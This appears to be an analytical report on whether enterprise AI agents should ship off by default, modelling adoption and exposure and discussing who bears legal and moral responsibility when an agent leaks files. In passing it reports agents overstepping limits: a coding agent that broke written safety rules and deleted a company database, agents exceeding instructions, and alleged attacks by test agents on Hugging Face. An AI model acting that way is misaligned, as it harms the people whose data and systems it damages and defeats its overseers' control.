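Only the vendor knows how many people have licences. Public figures usually count businesses, and the results depend heavily on which businesses are counted. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The US Census Bureau's survey, as charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, found that 24.6% of American businesses were using AI at about the same time. The higher figure appears to come from Ramp, which manages company spending and whose customers may be keener on new software than most businesses.

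The share of users whose administrator allows the agent depends on the default and changes over time, so it needs its own small model, described below.

In the earlier evidence, the share of people who started using the AI tools ranged from about 40% in Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots to more than 90% in the Copilot experiment.

Ninety percent of Copilot licence-holders had tried it and 37% were still active in a typical week, which gives a continuation rate of about 41%. Weekly use can also be very light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, which found that 69% of firms used AI but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

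An agent can stay available long after most employees have lost interest. *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reported a survey of 2,002 technology executives by the research company Gartner. About one AI project in five succeeded, yet only 17% of the executives had guidelines for abandoning low-value AI already in regular use. Counting the workspaces that allow an agent would therefore miss much of a decline in its use.

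### How fast do administrators enable an agent?

The simplest model assumes that, each month, the same fraction of the remaining administrators switch the agent on. Write *h* for this monthly rate of enabling and *t* for the number of months since release. With the agent off by default, the share of workspaces that have enabled it is

*E*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*ht*).

When the agent is on by default, the share of administrators who keep it on is 1 − *q*, where *q* is the share who opt out. This assumes, for simplicity, that all opt-outs happen at the start.

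If *h* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.10, 1 − exp(−0.3) = 26% of workspaces have enabled an off-by-default agent by month six, compared with 90% if the agent was on by default. By month 12, the share for the off-by-default agent rises to 45%.

The value of *h* is the weakest part of the forecast, but KPMG's survey of large American companies gives a rough idea of it. The share that had deployed agents rose from 11% in early 2025 to 62% in the third quarter of 2026, according to KPMG. Over 18 months, that implies

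*h* = ln(0.89 / 0.38) / 18 ≈ 0.047.

This is close to the illustrative 0.05, which is a problem because KPMG counts agents of any kind and a forecast usually concerns just one. KPMG also describes the 62% in two ways, as companies deploying agents and as companies "building, testing, or deploying" them. The second description would include companies with only a test version.

Other series give much lower rates. The Census figure for all American businesses rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, or about 0.009 a month among businesses that had not yet started. Most of those businesses are small and may have had no particular reason to want AI. Kent Applied's chart also marks a change in the wording of the question, which may account for part of the rise. When Microsoft made multi-factor login free but left it optional, use grew at only about 0.001 a month.

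Companies' plans suggest the opposite. Gartner surveyed 2,501 technology executives in May and June 2025 (Gartner, 2025). Only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, and a further 42% planned to within a year, according to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*. Hyland's *2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle™ for Agentic AI* also gives the 42% figure. If all the organisations planning to deploy agents had done so, *h* would have been about 0.06.

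A range of 0.02 to 0.10 is reasonable for an agent that comes with software a company already uses. The low end fits a specialised agent that few employees have heard of, and the high end fits one that employees are already asking for.

### From enabling to exposure

The share of workspaces with the agent at month six leaves out how long each one has had it. Exposure adds this up. One organisation with the agent available for one month contributes one organisation-month, and over *T* months the average organisation contributes

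*A* = *T* − (1 − exp(−*hT*)) / *h*

if the agent stays off until someone enables it. Over a year, this is 12 − 0.451 / 0.05, or about 3.0 organisation-months.

If the agent is on from the start, exposure is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Keeping it off by default therefore cuts approved exposure by about 72%.

If nobody enables the agent early during a two-week notice period and 10% refuse it, exposure is 0.9 × (12 − 0.46), or about 10.4, which is 4% less than with no notice period. A 28-day notice period reduces exposure by about 8%. Treating a notice period as a lasting off default would therefore make a forecast of exposure wrong by a factor of more than three.

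### When blocked use moves elsewhere

To include substitution, write *s* for the share of blocked use that moves elsewhere and *r* for the risk of an hour of that use compared with an hour of approved use. Total exposure, weighted by risk, is then

*A* + *sr*(*T* − *A*).

With *s* = 0.3 and equal risk (*r* = 1), exposure is 2.98 + 0.3 × 9.02 = 5.68 if the agent stays off by default. If the agent is on by default, exposure is 10.8 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 11.16, because the administrators who opt out also push some use elsewhere. The off default therefore cuts exposure by 49%, compared with 72% when no use moves elsewhere.

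The benefit shrinks further if unapproved use is riskier. The difference between the two defaults is

(*A*ₒₙ − *A*ₒ𝒻𝒻)(1 − *sr*),

and it disappears when *r* = 1/*s*, or about 3.3 in this case. The break-even point does not depend on how quickly administrators enable the agent or how many opt out. At twice the risk, the off default still cuts exposure by 27%. At five times the risk, it raises exposure by 31%.

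It is an open question whether unapproved use is more than 3.3 times as risky. Gartner (2026) warned in April that employees who cannot work in approved tools will probably turn to shadow AI, "which presents far greater risks". In May, Gartner (2026) added that over-restricting simple agents "drives shadow development". Both are analysts' judgements, given without measurements. A forecaster should use a separate *r* for each kind of harm, because moving to a personal chatbot raises the risk of a leak but lowers the risk of a wrong action.

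### Which assumptions matter most?

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their original values. Each figure is the reduction in exposure from keeping the agent off by default, compared with having it on from the start.

| Assumption changed | Approved use only | With substitution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 49% |
| Administrators enable more slowly (*h* = 0.02) | 88% | 59% |
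| Administrators enable faster (*h* = 0.10) | 54% | 36% |
| Fewer opt out (*q* = 0.05) | 74% | 51% |
| More opt out (*q* = 0.20) | 69% | 45% |
| Less use moves elsewhere (*s* = 0.1) | 72% | 64% |
| More use moves elsewhere (*s* = 0.5) | 72% | 34% |
| Period of 24 months | 54% | 36% |
| Only 60% of organisations would ever enable it | 83% | 57% |

The opt-out rate has little effect on the forecast, so forecasters don't need to settle whether 80% or 95% of administrators would leave an agent on. The rate of enabling and the amount of substitution matter much more, and researchers have measured both badly.

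Doubling the period has the same effect as doubling *h*, because the percentage depends on their product. A one-year study will therefore make an off default look more protective than a two-year study will.

The formula fails over longer periods because it assumes that every administrator eventually enables the agent. After about 46 months, it gives the absurd result that more workspaces would have the agent under the off default than under the on default. A longer forecast needs a ceiling on adoption, as in the last row of the table, where 40% of organisations never enable the agent.

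### Where the model goes wrong

The organisations that enable an agent first are often the ones that will use it most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Suppose a fifth of organisations employ half of all workers and enable agents at *h* = 0.20, while the rest enable them at *h* = 0.02. After six months, 23% of organisations would have enabled the agent, but 41% of workers would have access to it. An off default would then delay much less use than a count of organisations suggests.

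The same mixture makes forecasts too high if they assume that *h* will stay at the value measured in the first few months. The eager organisations enable agents early, so the average rate of enabling in this example falls from about 0.044 a month in the first half-year to 0.029 in the second.

Vendors also reverse their defaults, as GitHub did in less than a year. If an agent is initially off by default and the vendor switches it on after four months for everyone except the 10% who refuse, exposure over the year is about 7.6 organisation-months. The reduction is then 30%, compared with 72% if the default stays off. A forecaster who gives this reversal an even chance would expect about 5.3 organisation-months. Much of the uncertainty in a forecast can therefore come from the vendor's plans rather than from how administrators behave.

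Changes in demand raise or lower *h*. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents are rapidly becoming more capable, especially at writing software, but that their unreliability still affects companies' willingness to deploy them. A release that makes an agent more dependable could raise *h* within weeks, and a widely reported accident could lower it just as fast.

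The model doesn't include administrators turning an agent off after it has been enabled. If administrators disable the agent each month in 2% of the workspaces that have it, about 41% of workspaces have it after a year instead of 45%. The gap widens later, because with these removals the share levels off at about 71%.

Finally, organisations may copy one another. Marketing researchers have modelled this since Frank Bass's work in 1969 by letting the rate of adoption rise with the share who have already adopted. Replacing the constant *h* with 0.02 + 0.15*E* makes the model's administrators more willing to enable the agent as others do. After a year, 44% of workspaces have enabled it, almost the same as before. But only 17% have done so by month six, compared with 26% under the constant rate, and 87% have by month 24, compared with 70%.

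These numbers are invented. The two versions are hard to tell apart from a year-end survey alone, but they would lead to different decisions. A vendor that saw only 17% after six months might conclude that customers don't want the agent, even though most of them are about to enable it.

### What is a delay worth?

When an agent is off by default, part of the effect is only to delay its use. The delay makes use safer only if someone finds and fixes faults in the meantime, or if customers use the time to set up better controls.

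Suppose an employee will use an agent for exactly a year, starting either now or in three months. If the agent is just as likely to send a confidential discount to the wrong customer in March as it was in December, the delay moves the mistake without preventing it. If fixes lower the risk of each hour of use by a steady monthly rate *f*, a delay of *d* months cuts the expected harm by

1 − exp(−*fd*).

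At *f* = 0.10, a three-month delay cuts it by 26% and a two-week notice period cuts it by about 4.5%. Neither reduces it when *f* = 0.

Adding the same rate of fixing to the earlier example raises the first-year benefit of a lasting off default from 72% to 77%, before accounting for substitution. Most of the benefit still comes from lower use, but each month of approved use is also about 18% less risky on average because more of it happens after the fixes.

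Vendors find many faults when people use the product, so if every customer waited, *f* would depend on the vendor's own testing. An off default therefore works best when a smaller group is already using the agent and reporting problems. OpenAI's practice of releasing new functions to individuals first could provide such a group, although individual accounts won't reveal faults that depend on how a large company's departments share files.

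The rate can also be negative. Attackers learn how to manipulate an agent while its developers learn how to protect it, and a new model or connection can introduce new faults. GitHub switches on future models under one default, so a customer who waited for the first model gets no similar wait for the next.

Vendors could estimate *f* from their own records by comparing serious incidents per million tasks in each month after release. Gartner offers only indirect evidence, writing that many of the mechanisms for managing agents' "risk, trust and cost are still maturing". This suggests that waiting could help, but it doesn't show whether two weeks, three months or two years would be long enough.

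Waiting also means losing the time an agent could have saved. In the experiment described earlier, Copilot cut the time workers spent on e-mail by 1.3 hours a week. If an agent saved the same amount, each user would lose about 17 hours over a three-month delay.

### How have published forecasts done?

The best-known forecast is from August 2025, when Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents built for particular tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Less than a month before the deadline, there is no matching count of applications to check the forecast against.

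The wording makes the forecast even harder to judge. The announcement gives 40% in its headline and opening but later says "up to 40%", which would be true of any lower figure. Gartner also counts applications, not users. An application counts even if its agent is off by default and no administrator ever enables it, so the forecast could come true while hardly anyone uses the agents.

It is also hard to reconcile with another Gartner forecast, that 33% of business software will include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. ClawBeat's *Agentic AI* (2026) still repeated the 33% forecast in August 2026. Gartner may define "agentic AI" more strictly than "task-specific agents", because otherwise the two forecasts would imply that the share falls after 2026.

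KPMG's 62% does not confirm the 40% forecast, because a large company may have hundreds of applications and needs an agent in only one of them to count towards the 62%.

Forecasts about coding agents can be checked more closely. Gartner expected coding agents to make 20% of public commits (saved changes to openly published code) by the end of 2026. *가트너 2027 기술 트렌드 10개, 넷은 AI 에이전트 관리 기술* (Lee, 2026) compares this with a tracker from Amplifying that found signs of an agent in 19.4% of public pull requests in August. Lee cautions that the units differ, since one pull request can bundle many commits. Some developers also remove the signs that an agent did the work. Still, the forecast looks roughly right, and many developers choose their own tools without an administrator.

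Executives' plans for agents can also be compared with what happened. In Gartner's survey, 17% had deployed agents in mid-2025 and another 42% planned to within a year, for a total of 59%. The global KPMG survey that Insurance-Canada.ca reported in March 2026 found that 59% of companies were scaling agents or coordinating several. The match is partly luck, because Gartner surveyed companies of all sizes, while three quarters of KPMG's respondents worked at companies with revenue above $1 billion. Still, it is some evidence that the plans were not fantasy.

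Businesses have been good at forecasting their own use of AI over six months. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of American firms planned to use AI within six months, and Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption in June matched this. From December 2025 to early May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October, 24.6% were using it, slightly above that range. These firms were forecasting any use of AI, which is easier to achieve than a working agent.

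Forecasts that a boom will end have been less reliable so far. In March 2026, *Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) described agent deployment as having "already surged and retreated", citing the dip in KPMG's figures in late 2025. By September 2026, KPMG's figure was 62%. Gartner still expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). That forecast is compatible with KPMG's figure, since a company can cancel four out of ten agent projects and still count as having deployed an agent.

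Published figures probably differ more because of definitions than because of forecasting skill. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in late 2025 about 18% of firms had adopted AI, while 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Employees of large firms are one reason for the gap, and people who use AI without their employer's knowledge may be another. A useful forecast has to specify the survey, the question and the date.

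### Five forecasts that public data can settle

The probabilities below are judgements informed by the model. Each is a range because different reasonable values of *h*, or of the chance that a vendor changes its mind, give different probabilities.

| Forecast | How to settle it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20% of public pull requests in December 2026 show signs of a coding agent | Amplifying's tracker, by 31 March 2027 | 75–88% |
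| At least 29% of US businesses use AI at the end of June 2027 | Census Bureau survey, by 31 July 2027 | 60–75% |
| At least 65% of large US companies report having deployed agents in the second quarter of 2027 | KPMG's quarterly survey, by 31 July 2027 | 60–75% |
| OpenAI switches on event-triggered tasks by default for Enterprise workspaces by 30 June 2027 | OpenAI's release notes | 15–30% |
| GitHub still switches on unconfigured Copilot features by default on 30 June 2027 | GitHub's documentation | 80–92% |

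For the pull-request forecast to come true, the figure only has to rise slightly from August's 19.4%. The main risk is that agents stop leaving visible signs of their work, or that Amplifying changes how it detects those signs.

If the Census figure keeps rising at 0.009 a month from 24.6%, it would reach about 30% by the end of June 2027. A change to the survey is a bigger risk to this forecast than a sudden fall in use. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so the older figures can't be compared with the newer ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Bureau has since had trouble with an executive order on "super intelligence". If the Bureau changes the question again, the forecast should be void.

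KPMG's figure would reach about 75% by mid-2027 if it kept rising at the rate it has since early 2025. But the chance that it reaches even 65% by then is at most three in four, because stricter definitions could lower it again, as they apparently did in late 2025.

OpenAI has been slow to switch on functions that let outside material reach an agent, so the probability that it will switch on event-triggered tasks is low. But it switched on plugin sharing without first announcing a date, so it would not be a great surprise if it did the same with event-triggered tasks.

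GitHub has little reason to reverse its default for Copilot features so soon, though it has changed how it treats unconfigured settings before. It may require administrators to make an explicit choice for its model policy, and a reversal would most likely come from extending that requirement to features. Features would then no longer switch on when an administrator does nothing.

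## Who is responsible when an administrator lets in an agent that does harm?

Suppose an administrator enables the sales agent and gives it access to the company's shared drive. An employee asks it to send a customer the latest contract. The agent attaches a whole folder, including other customers' prices and their staff's private phone numbers, and sends it to a different company with a similar name. In a forecast of exposure, this would be one harmful task among many, but somebody still has to pay for the damage.

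Legal liability determines whom an injured person can sue and whom a regulator can fine. A contract determines how the vendor and the employer split losses, but it cannot remove the rights of people who never signed it. Moral blame depends on what each person knew and could have done. A court could order the employer to pay, and the contract could stop the employer from recovering the money from the vendor, even if most of the blame belongs to a manager at the vendor who released the agent with a known fault.

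Employers are usually liable to outsiders for their employees' mistakes, so the administrator will rarely pay for the harm herself and is more likely to lose her job.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the vendor is the provider because it develops the AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system "under its authority", and neither definition depends on who switched the system on.

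The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's most demanding duties, which apply only to high-risk systems. An employer must follow the provider's instructions, put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must tell workers before using the system at work. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

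None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready.

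The sales agent probably won't count as high-risk even then, because sending contracts is not among the uses the Act lists. It might if the personnel department used it to rank job applicants. datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that a deployer that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the provider's duties. An administrator who gives a general-purpose agent to recruiters could therefore bring heavy legal duties on her employer without realizing it. Even if a vendor's terms of service exclude such uses, they count as part of the system's purpose if its marketing or examples promote them.

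*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider's first task is to list all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A provider would struggle to do this alone, because each customer's administrator connects different systems.

The duties already in force are lighter. Transparency rules have applied since August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which replaced a stricter duty to ensure it. These duties would not compensate the customers whose prices leaked.

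Data protection law matters more here because the folder contained personal data. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "data protection by default", which means an organisation should use only the personal data it needs for each purpose unless someone decides otherwise. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which in this case is normally the employer. If the vendor's default lets the agent read the whole shared drive, the employer has to narrow that access. The regulation only encourages software makers to design products that make compliance possible, so Europe's main legal rule about defaults binds the customer more tightly than the vendor that sets them.

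The employer would also have to report the leak to its data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The people whose phone numbers leaked could claim compensation. The vendor is usually a processor, meaning it handles data on the employer's instructions. It is liable only if it breaks the rules for processors or departs from those instructions.

The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, brings AI systems under strict liability, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*. An injured person must show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless, and the directive makes the defect easier to prove. A customer that substantially modifies an AI system can also become liable, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act deployer complete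 operator guide*.

The directive would do little for the victims of this leak. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal files, but it does not cover a company's financial losses or a breach of privacy on its own. If the agent had deleted an employee's family photos instead, she might have a claim against the vendor.

### Negligence and the first court decisions

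In the United States, someone suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the loss through that failure. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that AI agents fit this test badly. Courts often refuse to treat software as a product, which leaves victims with a negligence claim. Because the agent is unpredictable, it is hard to prove that anyone should have foreseen the harm. An AI agent is also not an "agent" in the legal sense, because it cannot consent to act for someone or owe them duties.

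The defence that nobody could have foreseen the harm is getting weaker. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions mean that deployers ought to know such harm is possible. An administrator who enabled an agent in 2024 therefore had a better excuse than one who does so now. This reasoning applies even more strongly to the vendor, which sees incidents from many customers.

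Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the harder problem that reasonable care may not eliminate the risk. A victim could then recover nothing in negligence because the vendor and the employer had both been careful.

The customers whose prices leaked have a simpler claim if the employer had promised to keep those prices confidential. The employer broke that promise, and in contract law it usually doesn't matter whether an agent or a clerk sent the files. The employer would probably have to pay the customers first and then try to recover the money from the vendor.

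Jurors may want to blame the agent itself. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, points out that someone else has to bear any share of fault assigned to an AI system. Suppose a jury puts 40% of the fault on the agent, 40% on the employer and 20% on the victim, for ignoring an earlier warning. If the employer takes on the agent's share, it pays 80% of the loss. If the employer and the victim divide that share in proportion to their own fault, the employer pays two thirds. On a loss of $900,000, the victim would receive $120,000 less under the second approach.

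There are legal grounds for holding the deployer liable for the agent's whole share of the harm. An employer is already liable for an at-fault employee's whole share, and strict product liability could have the same effect where it applies.

As of October 2026, no court had ruled on an AI agent's act as such, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). No legal system had yet set out how to divide responsibility among the provider of the agent's model, the suppliers of its tools, the deployer and the person who reviews its work.

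The best-known decision on a deployed AI system is a Canadian tribunal's 2024 ruling on Air Canada's chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket, but the airline refused to pay. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, describes the ruling as a small extension of earlier law on automated tools. An employer that blamed its AI sales agent would probably fail too, though the decision does not bind courts elsewhere and the chatbot only gave bad advice.

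Courts have also allowed claims against vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that Workday, which sells AI screening of job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent. The court did not decide whether Workday was liable. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves". A court might likewise reject the defence of a vendor that relies on approval prompts, although Google published the summaries itself, while the sales agent works for a customer.

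California's pending suit against OpenAI may not settle how vendors and customers share liability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that the state alleges 700 of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These were OpenAI's own test agents, so no customer's administrator had let them in.

Legislators have not agreed on who should be liable. Several US senators want both the makers and the users of advanced AI to face liability for its misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Some states have proposed joint liability for developers and deployers, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm*.

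### What the vendors' contracts say

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give dots and similar features, and are responsible for "actions [these features] take and content they share on your behalf". Customers must also supervise the agents, which includes reviewing their actions and communications.

In 2024, OpenAI's terms made customers solely responsible for how they used its products' outputs. The same principle now covers e-mails that the agent itself sends.

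OpenAI promises to indemnify Enterprise customers, meaning it will cover certain claims by outsiders, if output infringes someone's intellectual property. The clause does not mention leaked files. A customer can lose this protection by disabling or ignoring a relevant safety feature, and beta and preview features are not covered. An administrator who turns off a filter, or enables an agent still in preview, may therefore give up legal protection as well as take on more risk.

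Other clauses limit what a customer can recover even when the vendor is at fault. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes an OpenAI clause that bars either side from recovering indirect losses from the other. Anthropic's commercial terms do the same and cap total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*. If a company paid Anthropic $60,000 a year and a leak cost it $2 million, it could recover at most 3% of its loss. ConductAtlas found such clauses on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so they are ordinary software terms.

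ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic's customers must also cover Anthropic's legal costs and any damages when outsiders' claims arise from the customer's inputs or from use that breaks the rules. xAI, which makes the Grok models, holds customers responsible for everything they and their permitted users do in their accounts. That clause does not mention agents, so a customer could argue that an action an agent took unprompted was not a user's action. OpenAI's newer wording makes that argument harder to make.

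Large customers may negotiate better terms. A firm with 12 employees will probably have to accept the standard ones.

OpenAI also makes organisations responsible for installing security fixes promptly if they turn off automatic updates for its desktop app. It added this option on 6 August 2026 so that administrators could review new versions before employees received them. The option does not let administrators stay on a chosen version, provide a separate stable channel or extend support for old versions.

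This division of work is reasonable because OpenAI still has to write the fix, but once automatic updates are off, only the customer can install it. However, the notice covers customers who turn off a protective default. That does not mean a customer who turns on an agent should be responsible for the agent's hidden faults.

### If the vendor switched the agent on

Now suppose the administrator never configured the setting. The vendor announced the agent, waited 28 days and switched it on wherever the setting was unconfigured. The agent then sent the same folder to the same wrong company.

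| | Administrator enabled the agent | Vendor switched it on |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Employer answers to those harmed | Employer still does, but has a stronger case for making the vendor share the cost |
| Contract | OpenAI's terms put the agent's actions on the customer | The same terms apply, but the customer can dispute that it decided anything |
| Moral blame | Administrator shares it if she ignored a risk she could have found | More falls on the vendor, especially if the notice was easy to miss |

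The employer's responsibility to outsiders barely changes, because it had promised to keep the prices confidential, it was still the controller of the personal data, and its own employee gave the agent the task.

The employer's position against the vendor improves. Under the GDPR, a processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, and the employer could argue that leaving a setting alone is not an instruction to let an agent read the shared drive. The vendor would reply that the contract allows it to update the service and that it gave notice. The outcome would depend on the wording of the contract and the notice.

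The contract may not have required that notice. Under its 2025 services agreement, OpenAI may update its services and promises to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the services can do. Switching on an agent adds a function, so this clause would not oblige OpenAI to notify customers, though it often does.

Moral blame depends on why the administrator did nothing. When GitHub announced its new default for AI models, it told administrators who were happy with the change that they did not need to do anything. An administrator who read this and left the setting alone made a choice, unlike one who never saw the announcement, but their settings pages would look the same. An administrator who relied on GitHub's earlier rule, under which unconfigured features stayed off, is even harder to blame.

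### The Snowflake breaches

The 2024 breaches at customers of Snowflake, a cloud company that stores and analyses data, show how responsibility can be divided. Snowflake offered multi-factor login but let customers decide whether to require it, Candid.Technology reported. Criminals used malware to steal passwords, logged in to accounts that had no second factor and copied the data.

Investigators had identified 165 affected Snowflake customers by late June 2024, and none of them required multi-factor login, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2024). The breach at Ticketmaster alone affected an estimated 560 million people. Customers that required multi-factor login would probably have kept the attackers out, so these numbers do not show that most of Snowflake's customers were careless.

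Snowflake blamed its customers for the breaches. ITPro's *Snowflake data breach claims spark war of words over culpability* (2024) reported that on 2 June 2024 Snowflake's security chief, Brad Jones, denied that a fault in the platform had caused them. The industry's usual "shared responsibility" model supported his position. Under this model, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *Breach Debrief* describes, Snowflake secures the application, while customers control their settings and decide who can log in.

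Some outside experts largely agreed. The Identity Theft Resource Center reported no sign that Snowflake's own security had failed. Biasini, McKay and Venere, writing for the security group Cisco Talos, said that "Snowflake isn't the issue here" and pointed to a wider shift towards attacks that use stolen logins.

The customers also had to deal with much of the aftermath. The breached organisations had to disclose what had happened, in at least two cases in filings to the US financial regulator, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach*.

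After the breaches, Snowflake announced in September 2024 that it would enforce multi-factor login by default for all human users in accounts created from October. Accounts that programs use to communicate with one another were exempt. Snowflake (2024) also said that by November 2025 it would block people from signing in with only a password. About nine months after the breaches, SC Media UK treated them as a catalyst for wider use of multi-factor login.

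Customers bore the blame and much of the immediate harm, but Snowflake made the lasting fix. Just over three months after blaming them, it announced a safer default for new accounts, and it planned to take about 17 months to end password-only logins. Its decision to change the default rather than just send customers another reminder suggests that it did not expect reminders to be enough.

Changing the default was not an admission of liability. A company can raise its standards after an accident even if it wasn't negligent before, and American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence.

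The comparison with agents is limited because Snowflake had a known fix that left its product almost as useful as before, whereas no single setting makes an agent safe. But if agents keep making the same mistake at many companies, vendors will probably come under similar pressure to change a default, regardless of their contract terms.

### Who could have prevented the leak most cheaply?

A vendor does not know that a customer's finance department keeps files on a shared drive, and it cannot tell a merger plan there from a sales brochure. The customer's administrator can find out what is stored there, test the agent with a few people and limit it to one folder. If her employer never had to pay for a leak, it would have little reason to give her time to do this.

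Vendors know how their agents fail. They can see faults across thousands of customers and fix them once for everyone. They also choose the default settings, which most administrators leave unchanged.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

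Suppose 10,000 customers each face an expected loss of $800 a year from misdirected files. For $1 million a year, the vendor could run a check that flags unlikely recipients and requires confirmation before sending. If the check prevents half the losses, it saves $4 million a year. The customers' administrators could prevent the same half by each spending $500 a year on permission reviews, but that would cost $5 million in total, five times as much as the vendor's check.

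For a company that keeps merger plans on its shared drive, the expected loss might be $5,000. The vendor's check would reduce that to $2,500, and a $500 review that halved the remaining loss would still save $1,250. In the example, therefore, the vendor was probably best placed to stop the agent from confusing two similar company names, and the administrator to keep it out of folders it didn't need.

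Incidents often combine misbehavior by the agent with weak controls around it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that deleted the main database in about nine seconds. The agent broke the company's written safety rules, but the company had left a powerful access key where the agent could find it, and the cloud platform did not ask for confirmation before deleting the data.

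One objection to Calabresi's test is that courts rarely know what prevention would have cost. Vendors could add that customers already accept the risk in return for a lower price, so making vendors liable would raise prices for careful customers too. The vendors' argument is good when customers know the risk and can bargain over it, but weaker when the vendor does not disclose failure rates and offers only standard terms.

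*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) proposes placing liability on the party best able to control the risk in advance, while protecting those who followed a careful process. This would give an administrator's employer a reason to review an agent properly, but companies might document a careful process without following one.

### Does the administrator take the blame for others?

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person protects the system and the company that built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

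The administrator fits this description only partly. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had minutes to understand what their aircraft was doing before it crashed. An administrator may have weeks to decide whether to let an agent in, and can refuse. The employee who answers 50 approval prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless, seems to fit it better.

An administrator can have the authority to refuse an agent without knowing that she should. She may have two weeks to decide, an announcement that mostly describes the agent's benefits, and no figures on how often it picks the wrong recipient. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that human reviewers become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little control over, unless the record shows what they could see. This suggests judging administrators by what they could see, too. If the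 settings page had warned that the agent could attach any file on the drive, the administrator would deserve more of the blame. If the vendor knew that the agent confused similar names and didn't tell her, the vendor would deserve most of the blame for that mistake, even though she turned the agent on.

### Secure by design

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants software makers to take more of this responsibility. In its 2023 guidance on "secure by design" software, written with partner agencies, CISA says makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes and deliver products that are safe to use without extra charges or expert configuration. Makers have traditionally published "hardening guides" that explain how to make a product safer. CISA prefers "loosening guides", which start from a safe product and explain the risk of relaxing each setting.

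Releasing an agent switched off fits this guidance well, but the vendor can't use the switch to transfer responsibility to customers. They have to turn the sales agent on to use it, so a vendor that takes responsibility for their security outcomes must also consider what happens afterward. Under CISA's approach, the vendor would have to choose safe settings for the agent once it is on and explain what each additional permission exposes.

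Vendors can reply that the guidance is voluntary, and Snowflake signed CISA's secure-by-design pledge only after the breaches. They can also reply that the guidance suits logins better than agents. Requiring a second login factor takes little away from a product, while blocking an agent from reading files or sending mail makes it safe mainly by removing much of what it can do.

The vendor could also choose a setting in between, where the sales agent starts with one folder and can draft e-mails but not send them. If an administrator read a clear warning and then opened the whole shared drive and allowed automatic sending, she would have made a real decision about the risk. If a single switch had turned on all that access, she would have had much less of a choice.
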